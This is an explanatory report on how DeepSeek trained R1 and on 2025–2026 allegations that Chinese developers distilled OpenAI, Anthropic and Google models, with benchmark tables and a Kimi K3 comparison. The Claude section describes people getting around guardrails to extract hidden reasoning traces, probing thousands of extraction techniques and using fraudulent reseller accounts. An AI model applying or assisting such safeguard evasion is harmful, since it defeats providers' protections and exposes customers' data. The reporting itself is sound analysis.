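It makes the text of attempts with a positive *A* more likely and that of the others less likely. A cap limits how far one update can change the model, and a penalty keeps the model close to an earlier version. Suppose two of eight attempts are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so *A* is 1.73 for each right attempt and −0.58 for each wrong one. If six are right, *A* is only 0.58 for each right attempt. Successes on hard problems therefore have more influence than successes on easy ones.

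DeepSeek had published this algorithm, called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in February 2024, seven months before o1. The usual alternative needs a second network, often as large as the model, to predict how well an attempt will turn out. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves memory and computing power.

If every attempt fails, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing. Subbarao Kambhampati, who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, made this point in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* and concluded that the method needs a base model that sometimes guesses right. V3-Base did, solving 15.6% of the AIME problems before reinforcement learning. Early in the project, DeepSeek had tried models with 7 billion and 16 billion weights, which made no meaningful progress on AIME.

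By the end of training, R1-Zero solved 77.9% of the AIME problems. Its answers had grown much longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" appeared five to seven times as often as at the start. The reinforcement learning included no examples of such checking, but V3-Base's pretraining data contained many worked solutions, so the training may have strengthened habits that were already there.

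### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese, was hard to read and often ignored instructions. DeepSeek therefore trained R1 from the same base model in four further stages:

1. It fine-tuned V3-Base on a few thousand readable solutions. R1-Zero had written the originals, software had filtered out wrong answers, and human annotators and DeepSeek-V3 (the finished assistant built on V3-Base) had helped to rewrite them in a conversational style.
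2. It ran reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, with an added reward for keeping to one language.
3. It used the resulting model to write about 600,000 correct reasoning examples, added about 200,000 on writing, translation and other tasks, and fine-tuned V3-Base on the whole set.
4. It ran reinforcement learning again, this time also on general requests, where other models scored how helpful and harmless the answers were.

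The table shows the scores at each stage. IF-Eval tests whether a model follows instructions about format. In AlpacaEval, another model compares answers to everyday requests.

| Version | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench (programming) | IF-Eval | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 50.0 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| After stage 1 | 59.0 | 57.5 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| After stage 2 | 74.0 | 63.5 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
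| After stage 3 | 78.1 | 64.6 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1, after stage 4 | 79.8 | 65.9 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

R1-Zero already had nearly all of R1's ability on AIME, and the first fine-tuning stage temporarily reduced it. The later stages mainly improved the model's programming and made it a much more useful assistant. In Stage 3, DeepSeek trained a fresh copy of its base model on the outputs of its own reasoning model, which is a form of distillation.

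### R1 beside o1

DeepSeek compared R1 with the version of o1 that OpenAI released to API customers on 17 December 2024. It used the o1 scores that OpenAI had reported, because o1's API was hard to access from mainland China. All figures are percentages except the Codeforces ratings, which work like chess ratings.

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | o1 (December 2024) | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 39.2 | 79.2 | 79.8 |
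| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 90.2 | 96.4 | 97.3 |
| Codeforces (programming contests) | 1,134 | 2,061 | 2,029 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 42.0 | 48.9 | 49.2 |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | 49.6 | 61.7 | 53.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 59.1 | 75.7 | 71.5 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 24.9 | 47.0 | 30.1 |

R1 had caught up with o1 on tasks whose answers a program can easily check, but it remained behind in science, code editing and especially factual knowledge. Memorised problems probably don't explain R1's mathematics scores, since it solved 75% of the problems on the February 2025 AIME, which was held after its release, compared with 80% for o1.

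R1's AIME score was also above the 74.4% that OpenAI announced in September. The lag on this test was therefore about four months from the announcement of o1, or five weeks from the December version. It was longer counting from when OpenAI first had o1 internally.

Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. For o1 it offers a speculative figure of 4 × 10²⁵, ten times as much. That figure assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and that the reasoning training added little. The comparison is therefore mostly between two base models. A common rule of thumb puts pretraining at six operations per active weight per token. V3-Base uses 37 billion weights for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives

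$$6 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times (14.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}$$

or most of the total for R1.

The reasoning training was cheap. DeepSeek reports using 147,000 GPU-hours in total to train R1-Zero, create the fine-tuning data and train R1, which would cost $294,000 at a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. R1-Zero's run lasted about 198 hours and R1's about 80, under 12 days in all. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* puts the additional cost of the base model at about $6 million. Neither figure includes salaries, failed experiments or earlier models.

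### OpenAI's allegation and DeepSeek's reply

The accusation that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models became public within ten days of R1's release. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Took OpenAI Data* (2025) reported that in autumn 2024, Microsoft's security researchers had seen people they believed might be linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API. OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had found evidence of distillation. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI say they blocked suspicious accounts possibly linked to DeepSeek*, the two companies had blocked the accounts. Nolan's *DeepSeek used OpenAI’s model to train its competitor using ‘distillation’* (2025) reported that David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, had repeated the claim. But Data Center Dynamics' *OpenAI claims DeepSeek used its model to train cheaper alternative*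 noted that OpenAI had provided no proof.

OpenAI gave more specific evidence to a US House committee, which published a report in April 2025. CyberScoop quotes its claim that DeepSeek employees "circumvented guardrails in OpenAI’s models to extract reasoning outputs". OpenAI also claimed that DeepSeek had used its models to grade responses, according to Claims Journal (2025). Grading is a separate way to benefit from a rival's model, because the student learns from its own answers and the rival's model only scores them. The committee found it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation to create R1, and Mahmood (2026) repeated this conclusion in testimony to the same committee.

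In February 2026, OpenAI sent the committee a memo. The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat* quotes the memo's claims that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from American models and had hidden where their requests came from. If the claims are accurate, DeepSeek did set out to distil American models, but they do not show that the data went into the first R1.

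In its September 2025 *Nature* paper, DeepSeek states that V3-Base learned only from ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data added on purpose. It acknowledges that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3-Base may have learned from them indirectly. However, the data ended in July 2024, two months before o1 came out, so V3-Base could have learned from text by GPT-4 but not by o1.

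DeepSeek told the paper's reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. According to the supplement, DeepSeek-V3 judged the reasoning answers that simple rules couldn't check, so OpenAI's models had no obvious role in grading reasoning.

Outside experts mostly found the reply credible. Huan Sun, of Ohio State University, told Scientific American that it was "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall, a reviewer from the AI company Hugging Face, could not completely rule out that R1 had trained on OpenAI's examples. But he noted that other groups had since reached high scores with reinforcement learning alone, so DeepSeek probably didn't need them. DeepSeek did not release the training data, and *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* criticizes the R1 paper's disclosure as opaque.

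DeepSeek also tested reinforcement learning on Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released in August 2024, before its training data could have included any text from o1. The resulting model solved 22.3% of the AIME 2024 problems, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's fine-tuned version. This supports the claim that a model can improve its reasoning without copying a reasoning model, though 22.3% is far below R1's 79.8%.

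Epoch AI also mentions evidence from comparing the words and phrases that different models overuse. The results could mean that DeepSeek first trained on text from OpenAI's models and later on text from Google's Gemini. Epoch AI is unsure how much weight this evidence deserves, and training on web pages full of ChatGPT's answers could leave similar traces.

### The dates in the US advisory

In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of large-scale distillation. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), lists 12 American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Most of the listed models did not yet exist when DeepSeek released the first V3 in December 2024 and the first R1 in January 2025.

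| Model on the advisory's list | Public release | Available before the first R1? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Yes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Yes |
| "GPT-4 Mini" | July 2024 or April 2025 | Possibly |
| "GPT-4 Nano" | Probably April 2025 | Probably not |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | Spring 2025 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | No |
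| Grok 4 | July 2025 | No |
| Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 | August 2025 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | No |

OpenAI never sold models named "GPT-4 Mini" or "GPT-4 Nano". By the first, the agencies may mean GPT-4o mini or GPT-4.1 mini, and by the second, GPT-4.1 nano. The last three models in the table also came out after mid-2025, when the alleged distillation for R1 and V3 had supposedly ended.

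DeepSeek kept using the names R1 and V3 for later versions, including an updated R1 in May 2025 and V3.2 at the end of that year. The eight models released after January 2025 could have helped to train only those later versions. Of the models on the list, only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps GPT-4o mini could have been teachers of the original R1, and none of them is a reasoning model. The list omits o1, although Quanta Magazine says the original accusation was about o1.

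In the advisory, the agencies say that DeepSeek targeted reasoning capabilities. But their detailed list of what DeepSeek extracted covers legal tasks, creative writing, question answering and tool use, and omits mathematics and competitive programming, where R1 matched o1. The agencies also call DeepSeek's published cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. That figure comes from the V3 technical report and covers only that model's training.

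### How much DeepSeek owed to OpenAI

Copying o1 through its API was feasible at the time. In November 2024, the O1 Replication Journey project, led by researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, reported in its second paper that it had fine-tuned a 72-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model on tens of thousands of long solutions distilled from o1. The resulting model beat o1-preview on AIME. The researchers warned that distillation limits a student model to its teacher's level and could keep young scientists from learning to solve such problems themselves.

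R1-Zero is the best evidence that DeepSeek did not depend on copying OpenAI's outputs. If DeepSeek's account is accurate, R1-Zero scored 77.9% on AIME without any fine-tuning examples, so data taken from OpenAI in autumn 2024 could have influenced it only through pretraining. Copied outputs would have been more useful for V3, the finished assistant, whose fine-tuning data DeepSeek partly reused in R1. They may therefore have improved R1's writing and general helpfulness, but they probably contributed little to its mathematics.

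Published methods contributed more. Chain-of-thought prompting was public by 2022, and many groups had worked on reinforcement learning for language models. DeepSeek had itself published a reinforcement learning method, GRPO, and used it to train a mathematics model. OpenAI's launch post didn't explain how to train a model like o1, so DeepSeek still had to discover which approaches worked. Its January 2025 preprint, *DeepSeek-R1*, describes two that failed: a model that scored each step of a solution, and a tree search like AlphaZero's.

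The existence proof probably had the greatest effect on timing. OpenAI had shown that reinforcement learning on long chains of thought kept improving performance as computing power increased. DeepSeek already had a suitable algorithm and was about to have a strong base model, and the final runs took less than two weeks. Several developers released reasoning models within four months, which also suggests that o1 prompted work many were ready to do. DeepSeek might have reached the same result without o1, but probably later.

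### How others copied R1

DeepSeek published R1's weights under the MIT licence and made the model's reasoning traces fully visible. It also released six smaller models distilled from R1. To make them, it fine-tuned four Qwen and two Llama models on the 800,000 examples from stage 3 (about 4.3 billion tokens), without reinforcement learning. The table shows the four distilled Qwen models and a 32-billion-weight Qwen model that DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning alone.

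| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen 7B, distilled | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen 14B, distilled | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen 32B, distilled | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
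| R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

The smallest student beat GPT-4o in mathematics but was far behind it in science and programming. For a model with 32 billion weights, distillation worked much better than reinforcement learning, even though the reinforcement learning run lasted more than 10,000 steps of 512 attempts each, or over 5 million in total. Copying was therefore cheaper and more effective for a developer with a small model and access to a strong teacher. None of the students equalled R1 on any of the four tests, and DeepSeek concluded that advancing the frontier would still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

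Within two weeks of R1's release, a team based mainly at Stanford University showed how little data a student model might need. The team made its model, s1, by training a Qwen model with 32 billion weights on only 1,000 questions with reasoning traces. Training took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs, about 7 GPU-hours, and cost less than $50. The first traces came from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking rather than R1, but the team soon released a version trained on R1's traces.

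The original s1 solved 50.0% of the AIME 2024 problems, and 56.7% when the researchers made it reason longer by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. They chose its 1,000 training questions from a pool of 59,000 for quality, difficulty and variety, and training on 1,000 questions picked at random gave much worse results. DeepSeek's student model of the same size trained on 800 times as many examples and scored 72.6%, so a small set could draw out much of the ability but not all of it.

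DeepSeek had released neither R1's training code nor its data, so in late January 2025 Hugging Face started Open-R1, a public project to reproduce them. Hugging Face planned to recreate the distilled models first, then the reinforcement learning behind R1-Zero, and finally the full series of training stages. In February, the project published R1's solutions to 220,000 mathematics problems, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on them came close to DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size. In May, it released 350,000 checked traces covering mathematics, programming and science, and declared the first step complete. By then, four months after R1 came out, the project had caught up with DeepSeek's distilled models but had not yet reproduced the reinforcement learning used to make R1.

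## The campaigns to copy Claude and other American models

Other developers could copy R1 openly, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep their best models closed. In 2026, they and the US government accused Chinese developers of getting around access restrictions to train on those models' outputs. In September, Anthropic attributed about 190 million exchanges with its Claude models to five companies. Published papers and a reported Chinese investigation give the accusations some support, but almost all the figures come from Anthropic's own records. The figures measure how much data the developers collected, not how much their models improved.

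### The accusations in order

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) mentions that Google published a "threat tracker" on the practice early in the year, and in February OpenAI sent Congress its memo about DeepSeek. On 23 February, Anthropic accused three companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000, less than 1% of the total, to DeepSeek, the best known of the three. Anthropic thought they mainly wanted Claude's skill at coding, using tools and reasoning through long tasks.

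On 23 April, the White House said in a memorandum that it had information about "industrial-scale campaigns" by foreign entities, mostly in China, to distil American models. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes the memorandum.

In June, Anthropic wrote to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee. It accused operators linked to Alibaba of using 25,000 fake accounts to hold 28.8 million exchanges with Claude, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*. That was more exchanges than in the three February campaigns combined. In July, the Trump administration accused Moonshot of illegally using Anthropic's technology to build its flagship model, according to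 The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026).

The joint advisory from NSA, CISA and FBI followed on 8 September. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu (under its international name, Z.AI). The agencies allege that these companies have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They also call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy.

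Two days later, Anthropic published its longest account, which covers seven Chinese developers. Five are also in the advisory. Anthropic adds the phone maker Xiaomi and the AI company SenseTime but does not mention StepFun.

OpenAI published its own report, *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, on 30 September. It describes an attempt, beginning in the first week of July, to extract the model reasoning that OpenAI hides from customers. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and had counted 15,000 suspicious users by 28 July, when it stopped the operation. OpenAI linked a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot, but could not tell whether all of it was connected.

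The attempts apparently continued. In October, The Information's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China’s AI Labs* reported that Chinese developers were using GPT-6 Astra to extract its capabilities. OpenAI had released the model in early September.

### What the September figures count

Anthropic gave counts for five of the seven developers in its September report, each for a different period. The last column shows each count divided by the number of days in its period, taking May to July as 92 days.

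| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

DeepSeek's total was about half of Moonshot's, but its daily rate was more than three times as high. Anthropic does not say how many exchanges DeepSeek had in the rest of the summer, so the totals are a poor guide to which company relied on Claude most.

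The June and September counts for Alibaba overlap, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, published by an American think tank, dates the activity in the June letter to between 22 April and 5 June. Of those 45 days, 36 also fall within the period the September count covers. If Alibaba's exchanges were spread evenly over the 45 days, about 23 million of the 28.8 million would appear in both counts, and the combined total would be about 157 million instead of 180 million.

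Under the same assumption, about 128 million exchanges remain for the 56 days after 5 June, or 2.3 million a day, compared with 640,000 a day in the earlier period. Alibaba may have collected much more after the letter, or Anthropic may have later found accounts it had missed. Anthropic puts the peak at nearly 3 million exchanges in a day, which fits either explanation.

A single training example may also span many exchanges. An agent usually sends a new request at each step of a job, so if it takes 50 steps to repair a program, it produces 50 exchanges but only one complete example. At that hypothetical rate, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would yield about 3 million examples. That would still be a large collection, since DeepSeek used 800,000 examples to train the small models it distilled from R1.

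The number of exchanges per account varied widely. At Alibaba's peak, each of its roughly 3,500 accounts averaged about 850 exchanges a day. Moonshot spread almost 300,000 requests over 5,380 accounts in ten days, or about six per account per day. The suspicious users that OpenAI saw on 24 and 25 July sent an average of four prompts each. A programmer could send that many in a morning, so a company that examined accounts one at a time would have little reason to suspect these users.

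### How the requests reached Claude

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. Developers there can get access through resellers, known as "transfer stations", which hold many accounts abroad and forward customers' requests. Anthropic alleges that resellers open accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards, and use access keys stolen from legitimate customers. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers.

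The resellers make bans less effective. When Anthropic closed a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved to a second pool. Some of the accounts in that pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. The US agencies say Chinese developers also reach the models through cloud providers and services that offer many companies' models, and save money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among their staff.

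A developer can also obtain Claude's answers without sending it any requests. Some resellers save what their customers ask and what Claude replies, often without the customers' knowledge, and sell the transcripts. Anthropic alleges that SenseTime bought such transcripts from data vendors. It also accuses MiniMax of setting up a reseller through a shell company. The service offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own, which Anthropic takes as a sign that MiniMax built it to collect conversations. Bought transcripts make the counts less complete, because the requests come from ordinary users and Anthropic may never learn who trained on the answers.

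Some developers allegedly also used their own customers' requests. According to Anthropic, Moonshot forwarded requests meant for its Kimi models to Claude, showed customers Claude's replies and saved some of the exchanges for training. DeepSeek did the same with selected customers who used its models through coding tools such as Claude Code. Xiaomi replayed its users' saved sessions through Claude to make training data, but Anthropic found no sign that it passed off Claude's replies as its own.

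Real requests are valuable because they cover the work people want done, including long programming jobs that are hard to invent. Anthropic suspects Xiaomi ran a free trial of its MiMo-V2-Pro model to attract such requests from foreign programmers, since most of the copying began as the trial was ending. The timing doesn't prove this, because companies also offer free trials to win customers.

Forwarding requests exposes customers' secrets to another company. Anthropic says the requests it received included surveillance footage from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, working passwords for a Russian government database and code from a major Chinese state-owned company. Anthropic doesn't know whether Moonshot told its customers that it was forwarding their requests.

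Forwarding also makes the service harder to judge. 林 (2026), in the Taiwanese news report *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑*, points out that users who rated a forwarded answer were partly rating Claude. Anyone who runs a model's published weights on their own computers avoids this problem.

### Training text, grading and engineering

Chinese developers allegedly used Claude in three ways, and only the first is distillation in the strict sense. In the first, they collected Claude's answers, and especially its reasoning, for their own models to imitate. Anthropic believes that Alibaba added the same instruction to each request to make Claude write out its reasoning before answering, then turned the results into examples for supervised fine-tuning and used them to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7.

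Moonshot and DeepSeek also tried to obtain the original reasoning traces, which Claude's API withholds. Anthropic alleges that both exploited a weakness in how the API handled hidden reasoning between conversations. Original traces can be better training data than explanations the model writes afterward, which can be plausible but omit its false starts and checks. In experiments by Guha and colleagues, a student model learned much less without such passages.

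Extraction often failed, so a count of exchanges can include many that yielded nothing useful. One developer tested over 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for revealing Claude's reasoning, and Anthropic's defences stopped the vast majority. The developer then ran a larger campaign using the techniques that had worked.

A second use was to have Claude grade or clean data. In February, Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had Claude score answers against a list of criteria, to use the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning. This helps with tasks such as writing a summary, where a program can't check whether the answer is good. Because the student model is never trained on text that Claude wrote, similar wording would be poor evidence of this kind of copying.

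Zhipu used Claude to judge its models' outputs, filter its training data and clean up reasoning traces it had already collected. Anthropic attributed to Zhipu over 3 million exchanges during ten days in June, and concluded that most of them were used to clean distilled text. If Zhipu passed each trace through Claude more than once, the number of exchanges would overstate the number of separate traces. Xiaomi also had Claude judge answers, and had it rewrite long conversations as cleaner examples.

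In one project before releasing GLM-5.3, Zhipu wrote hacking challenges based on public lists of software flaws. It had another American company's best model solve them and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the solutions. Anthropic reports that Zhipu first tried Fable, a stronger Anthropic model, but gave up because Fable's safeguards against hacking spoiled the results.

Developers also used Claude for engineering work. Alibaba's staff used it to work on internal software for building models, reinforcement learning environments and research into model design. SenseTime used it to write its distillation software and to start and monitor training runs. The US agencies say that MiniMax wrote and analysed code with Claude Code. Programmers in many countries use Claude in this way, and this use can speed up a rival's research even if none of Claude's text enters the training data.

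Anthropic does not consistently separate the three uses in its totals. Its figure for Zhipu clearly includes cleaning, and the company does not say how much of Alibaba's 151 million was engineering work.

### How strong the evidence is

Anthropic says it attributed the campaigns with high confidence. For the February campaigns, it compared IP addresses, request metadata and the servers involved. In some cases, other companies had seen the same operators. Anthropic traced some accounts to individual researchers at DeepSeek, and matched metadata from others to the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. In MiniMax's case, the timing of the requests matched its published product plans.

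The content of the requests is separate evidence of their purpose. The many customers who ask Claude to analyse data do not send tens of thousands of variations on one request through hundreds of coordinated accounts, so ordinary office use is an unlikely explanation for the largest campaigns. The requests are weaker evidence of who was responsible, since several companies and many individuals may share one reseller. SCSP cautions that a reseller's customers are not necessarily distilling anything, and that nobody has independently verified the counts.

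Outsiders cannot check the attributions because Anthropic has not published its logs. OpenAI revealed even less. Its report cites no technical evidence for the link to Moonshot, and the company told Johnson that it was withholding further details for security reasons.

The two companies' accounts support each other. Both describe Moonshot extracting hidden reasoning in July by a similar method, and OpenAI says other companies' models had the same weakness. But the accounts are not fully independent, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been working together against copying, and one company's suspicions could have influenced another's conclusions.

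The US advisory adds less evidence than its official status suggests. For DeepSeek and Moonshot, it lists models and skills without explaining how the agencies connected the requests to either company. Many of the models listed for DeepSeek came out too late to have been used to train the first R1. The Moonshot list includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI has published for anyone to download and use. The agencies also allege that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, but Opus is the only Claude model Anthropic names in its account of Moonshot. The agencies may have had other information that they did not publish.

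Chinese documents provide some evidence independent of the accusers. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports a Reuters review of more than 300 papers, patents, company filings, job advertisements and government documents. In April 2025, for instance, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, then scoring and refining it to train smaller Qwen models. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o's plans to train a small model to coordinate programming agents.

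A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was economic, because a developer short of computing power can pay for one difficult answer and reuse it many times. The papers show that Chinese developers distil American models and sometimes say so openly. The papers do not confirm the fake accounts or the forwarded requests, and the published projects are far smaller than the alleged campaigns.

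The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reported in September that China's internet regulator was investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot. The regulator sent staff to their offices and questioned managers and employees, according to 俄罗斯卫星通讯社's *媒体：中国调查深度求索与月之暗面数据安全问题* (2026), from the Chinese service of Russia's state news agency Sputnik. Stan (2026), in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*, notes that Alibaba's larger campaign was not the focus of the investigation. The regulator's reported concern was that military, police and company secrets had reached an American firm. The investigation suggests that Chinese officials took Anthropic's claim about forwarded requests seriously, though it doesn't establish that the claim is true.

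### Anthropic's interest in the dispute

Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and their models cost less. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public at a possible valuation of $1 trillion, as Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*. Jay Ritter, an expert on such sales, said the accusation could make Anthropic look strategically important to the United States, but he thought investors would worry more that rivals could copy its product and reduce its profits.

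Anthropic's policy interest is clearer. It has long supported American limits on selling advanced chips to China, and after the June letter its head of policy, Sarah Heck, urged Congress to respond with export controls on computing power. Critics cite the rapid progress of Chinese models as evidence that the limits don't work. Anthropic replies that much of this progress comes from American models, and that large-scale distillation itself requires advanced chips. The claim about chips is plausible, since a developer has to train a model on whatever it collects. Whether much of the progress comes from American models depends on how much the copied data improved Chinese models, which can't be inferred from the number of exchanges.

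Anthropic argues that the benefit was large. It says its own research found significant gains in coding, reasoning and tool use from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. It also found that a distilled model could acquire dangerous biological or hacking skills even when the data barely covered those subjects. But Anthropic's report gives no figures for either result. The gains would also depend on the student model and how well its developer filtered the data.

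### Replies from China and elsewhere

The accused companies have said little. Alibaba did not answer the Global Times in June or Reuters in November. After the September report, Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg, and DeepSeek did not respond to a request for comment made outside office hours, according to 林. Their silence is weak evidence of copying, since a company facing possible American sanctions has reasons to stay quiet even if it copied nothing.

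Chinese officials have rejected the accusations in general terms. In April, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the White House's claims "groundless" and an attack on China's AI industry. The day after the September advisory, another spokesperson, Mao Ning, attributed China's progress to its own research and open cooperation. The Commerce Ministry accused the United States of trying to monopolise the industry.

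Officials sounded more flexible in private. At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese regulators defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting against it where it amounted to intellectual property theft, a US official told Reuters. They made no firm commitments. Chinese government documents encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper, though Reuters found none that instructed companies to distil American models.

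Some critics say Anthropic is in no position to accuse others of theft. Tian Feng, a former dean of SenseTime's research institute, accused it of trying to "kick away the ladder" after climbing it. He and Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with Anthropic, both pointed to its use of other people's work. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors who said it had used their books without permission. Anthropic's own conduct is relevant to whether it can fairly complain, but not to whether others copied Claude.

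Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's research on threats, told Bloomberg that the company also uses distillation to improve its own models. He complained that rivals had used Claude without permission to shorten their research and undercut its price. In July, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, similarly defended learning from other models but said that companies should answer for breaking contracts or violating privacy.

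The main disagreement is over how much the copying achieved. The US official who described the Chengdu talks said Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work told Reuters that it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. When the White House accused Moonshot in July, researchers quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) objected that it had offered no evidence, and some credited Kimi K3's technical innovations instead.

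## Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro: how much did copying contribute?

Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026, scored close to the best American models. In October its successor, K3.1 Pro, came within three points of the leading closed model on a widely used index. The US government says Moonshot trained K3 partly on data from Claude, while Moonshot credits K3's performance to its own design and training. Copied data probably saved Moonshot some computing power, but nobody outside the company can say how much. Most of K3.1 Pro's improvement over K3 seems to come from reinforcement learning.

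### How close the two models came

Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July. It has 2.8 trillion weights, almost three times as many as the company's K2 models. It is a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only 16 of its 896 experts. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) acknowledged that K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis combines nine tests into its Intelligence Index. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave K3 a score of 57 and judged it comparable to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Fable 5 scored 60 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 59, but K3 cost about a third as much per task as Fable 5. The next-best open-weight model, Zhipu's GLM-5.2, scored 51.

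Coding and agent tasks make up 58% of the index, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), and K3 did worse on measures that give them less weight. One such measure is Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which estimates a single underlying ability from many tests, allowing for how hard each one is. On Epoch's index, scaling01 calculated a preliminary score of 155.5 for K3, compared with 160 for Fable 5. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 was behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old. K3 was therefore strongest in the skills that Anthropic says Moonshot wanted from Claude. That fits copying, but K3 could also be strong in those skills because customers pay for them and because a program can often check the results, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning.

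K3.1 Pro followed on 23 October, 99 days after K3. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on 5 November that anyone could download it. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) collected Artificial Analysis's published results for both Kimi models and for Claude Opus 5.5, the leader at the time. All figures are percentages except the index scores and the GDPval-AA ratings, which work like chess ratings.

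| Test | K3 | K3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | 44 | 55 | 58 |
| GDPval-AA (professional work) | 1,534 | 1,846 | 1,866 |
| AutomationBench-AA (business software) | 58 | 73 | 70 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 47 | 52 | 61 |
| CritPt (physics) | 23 | 25 | 32 |

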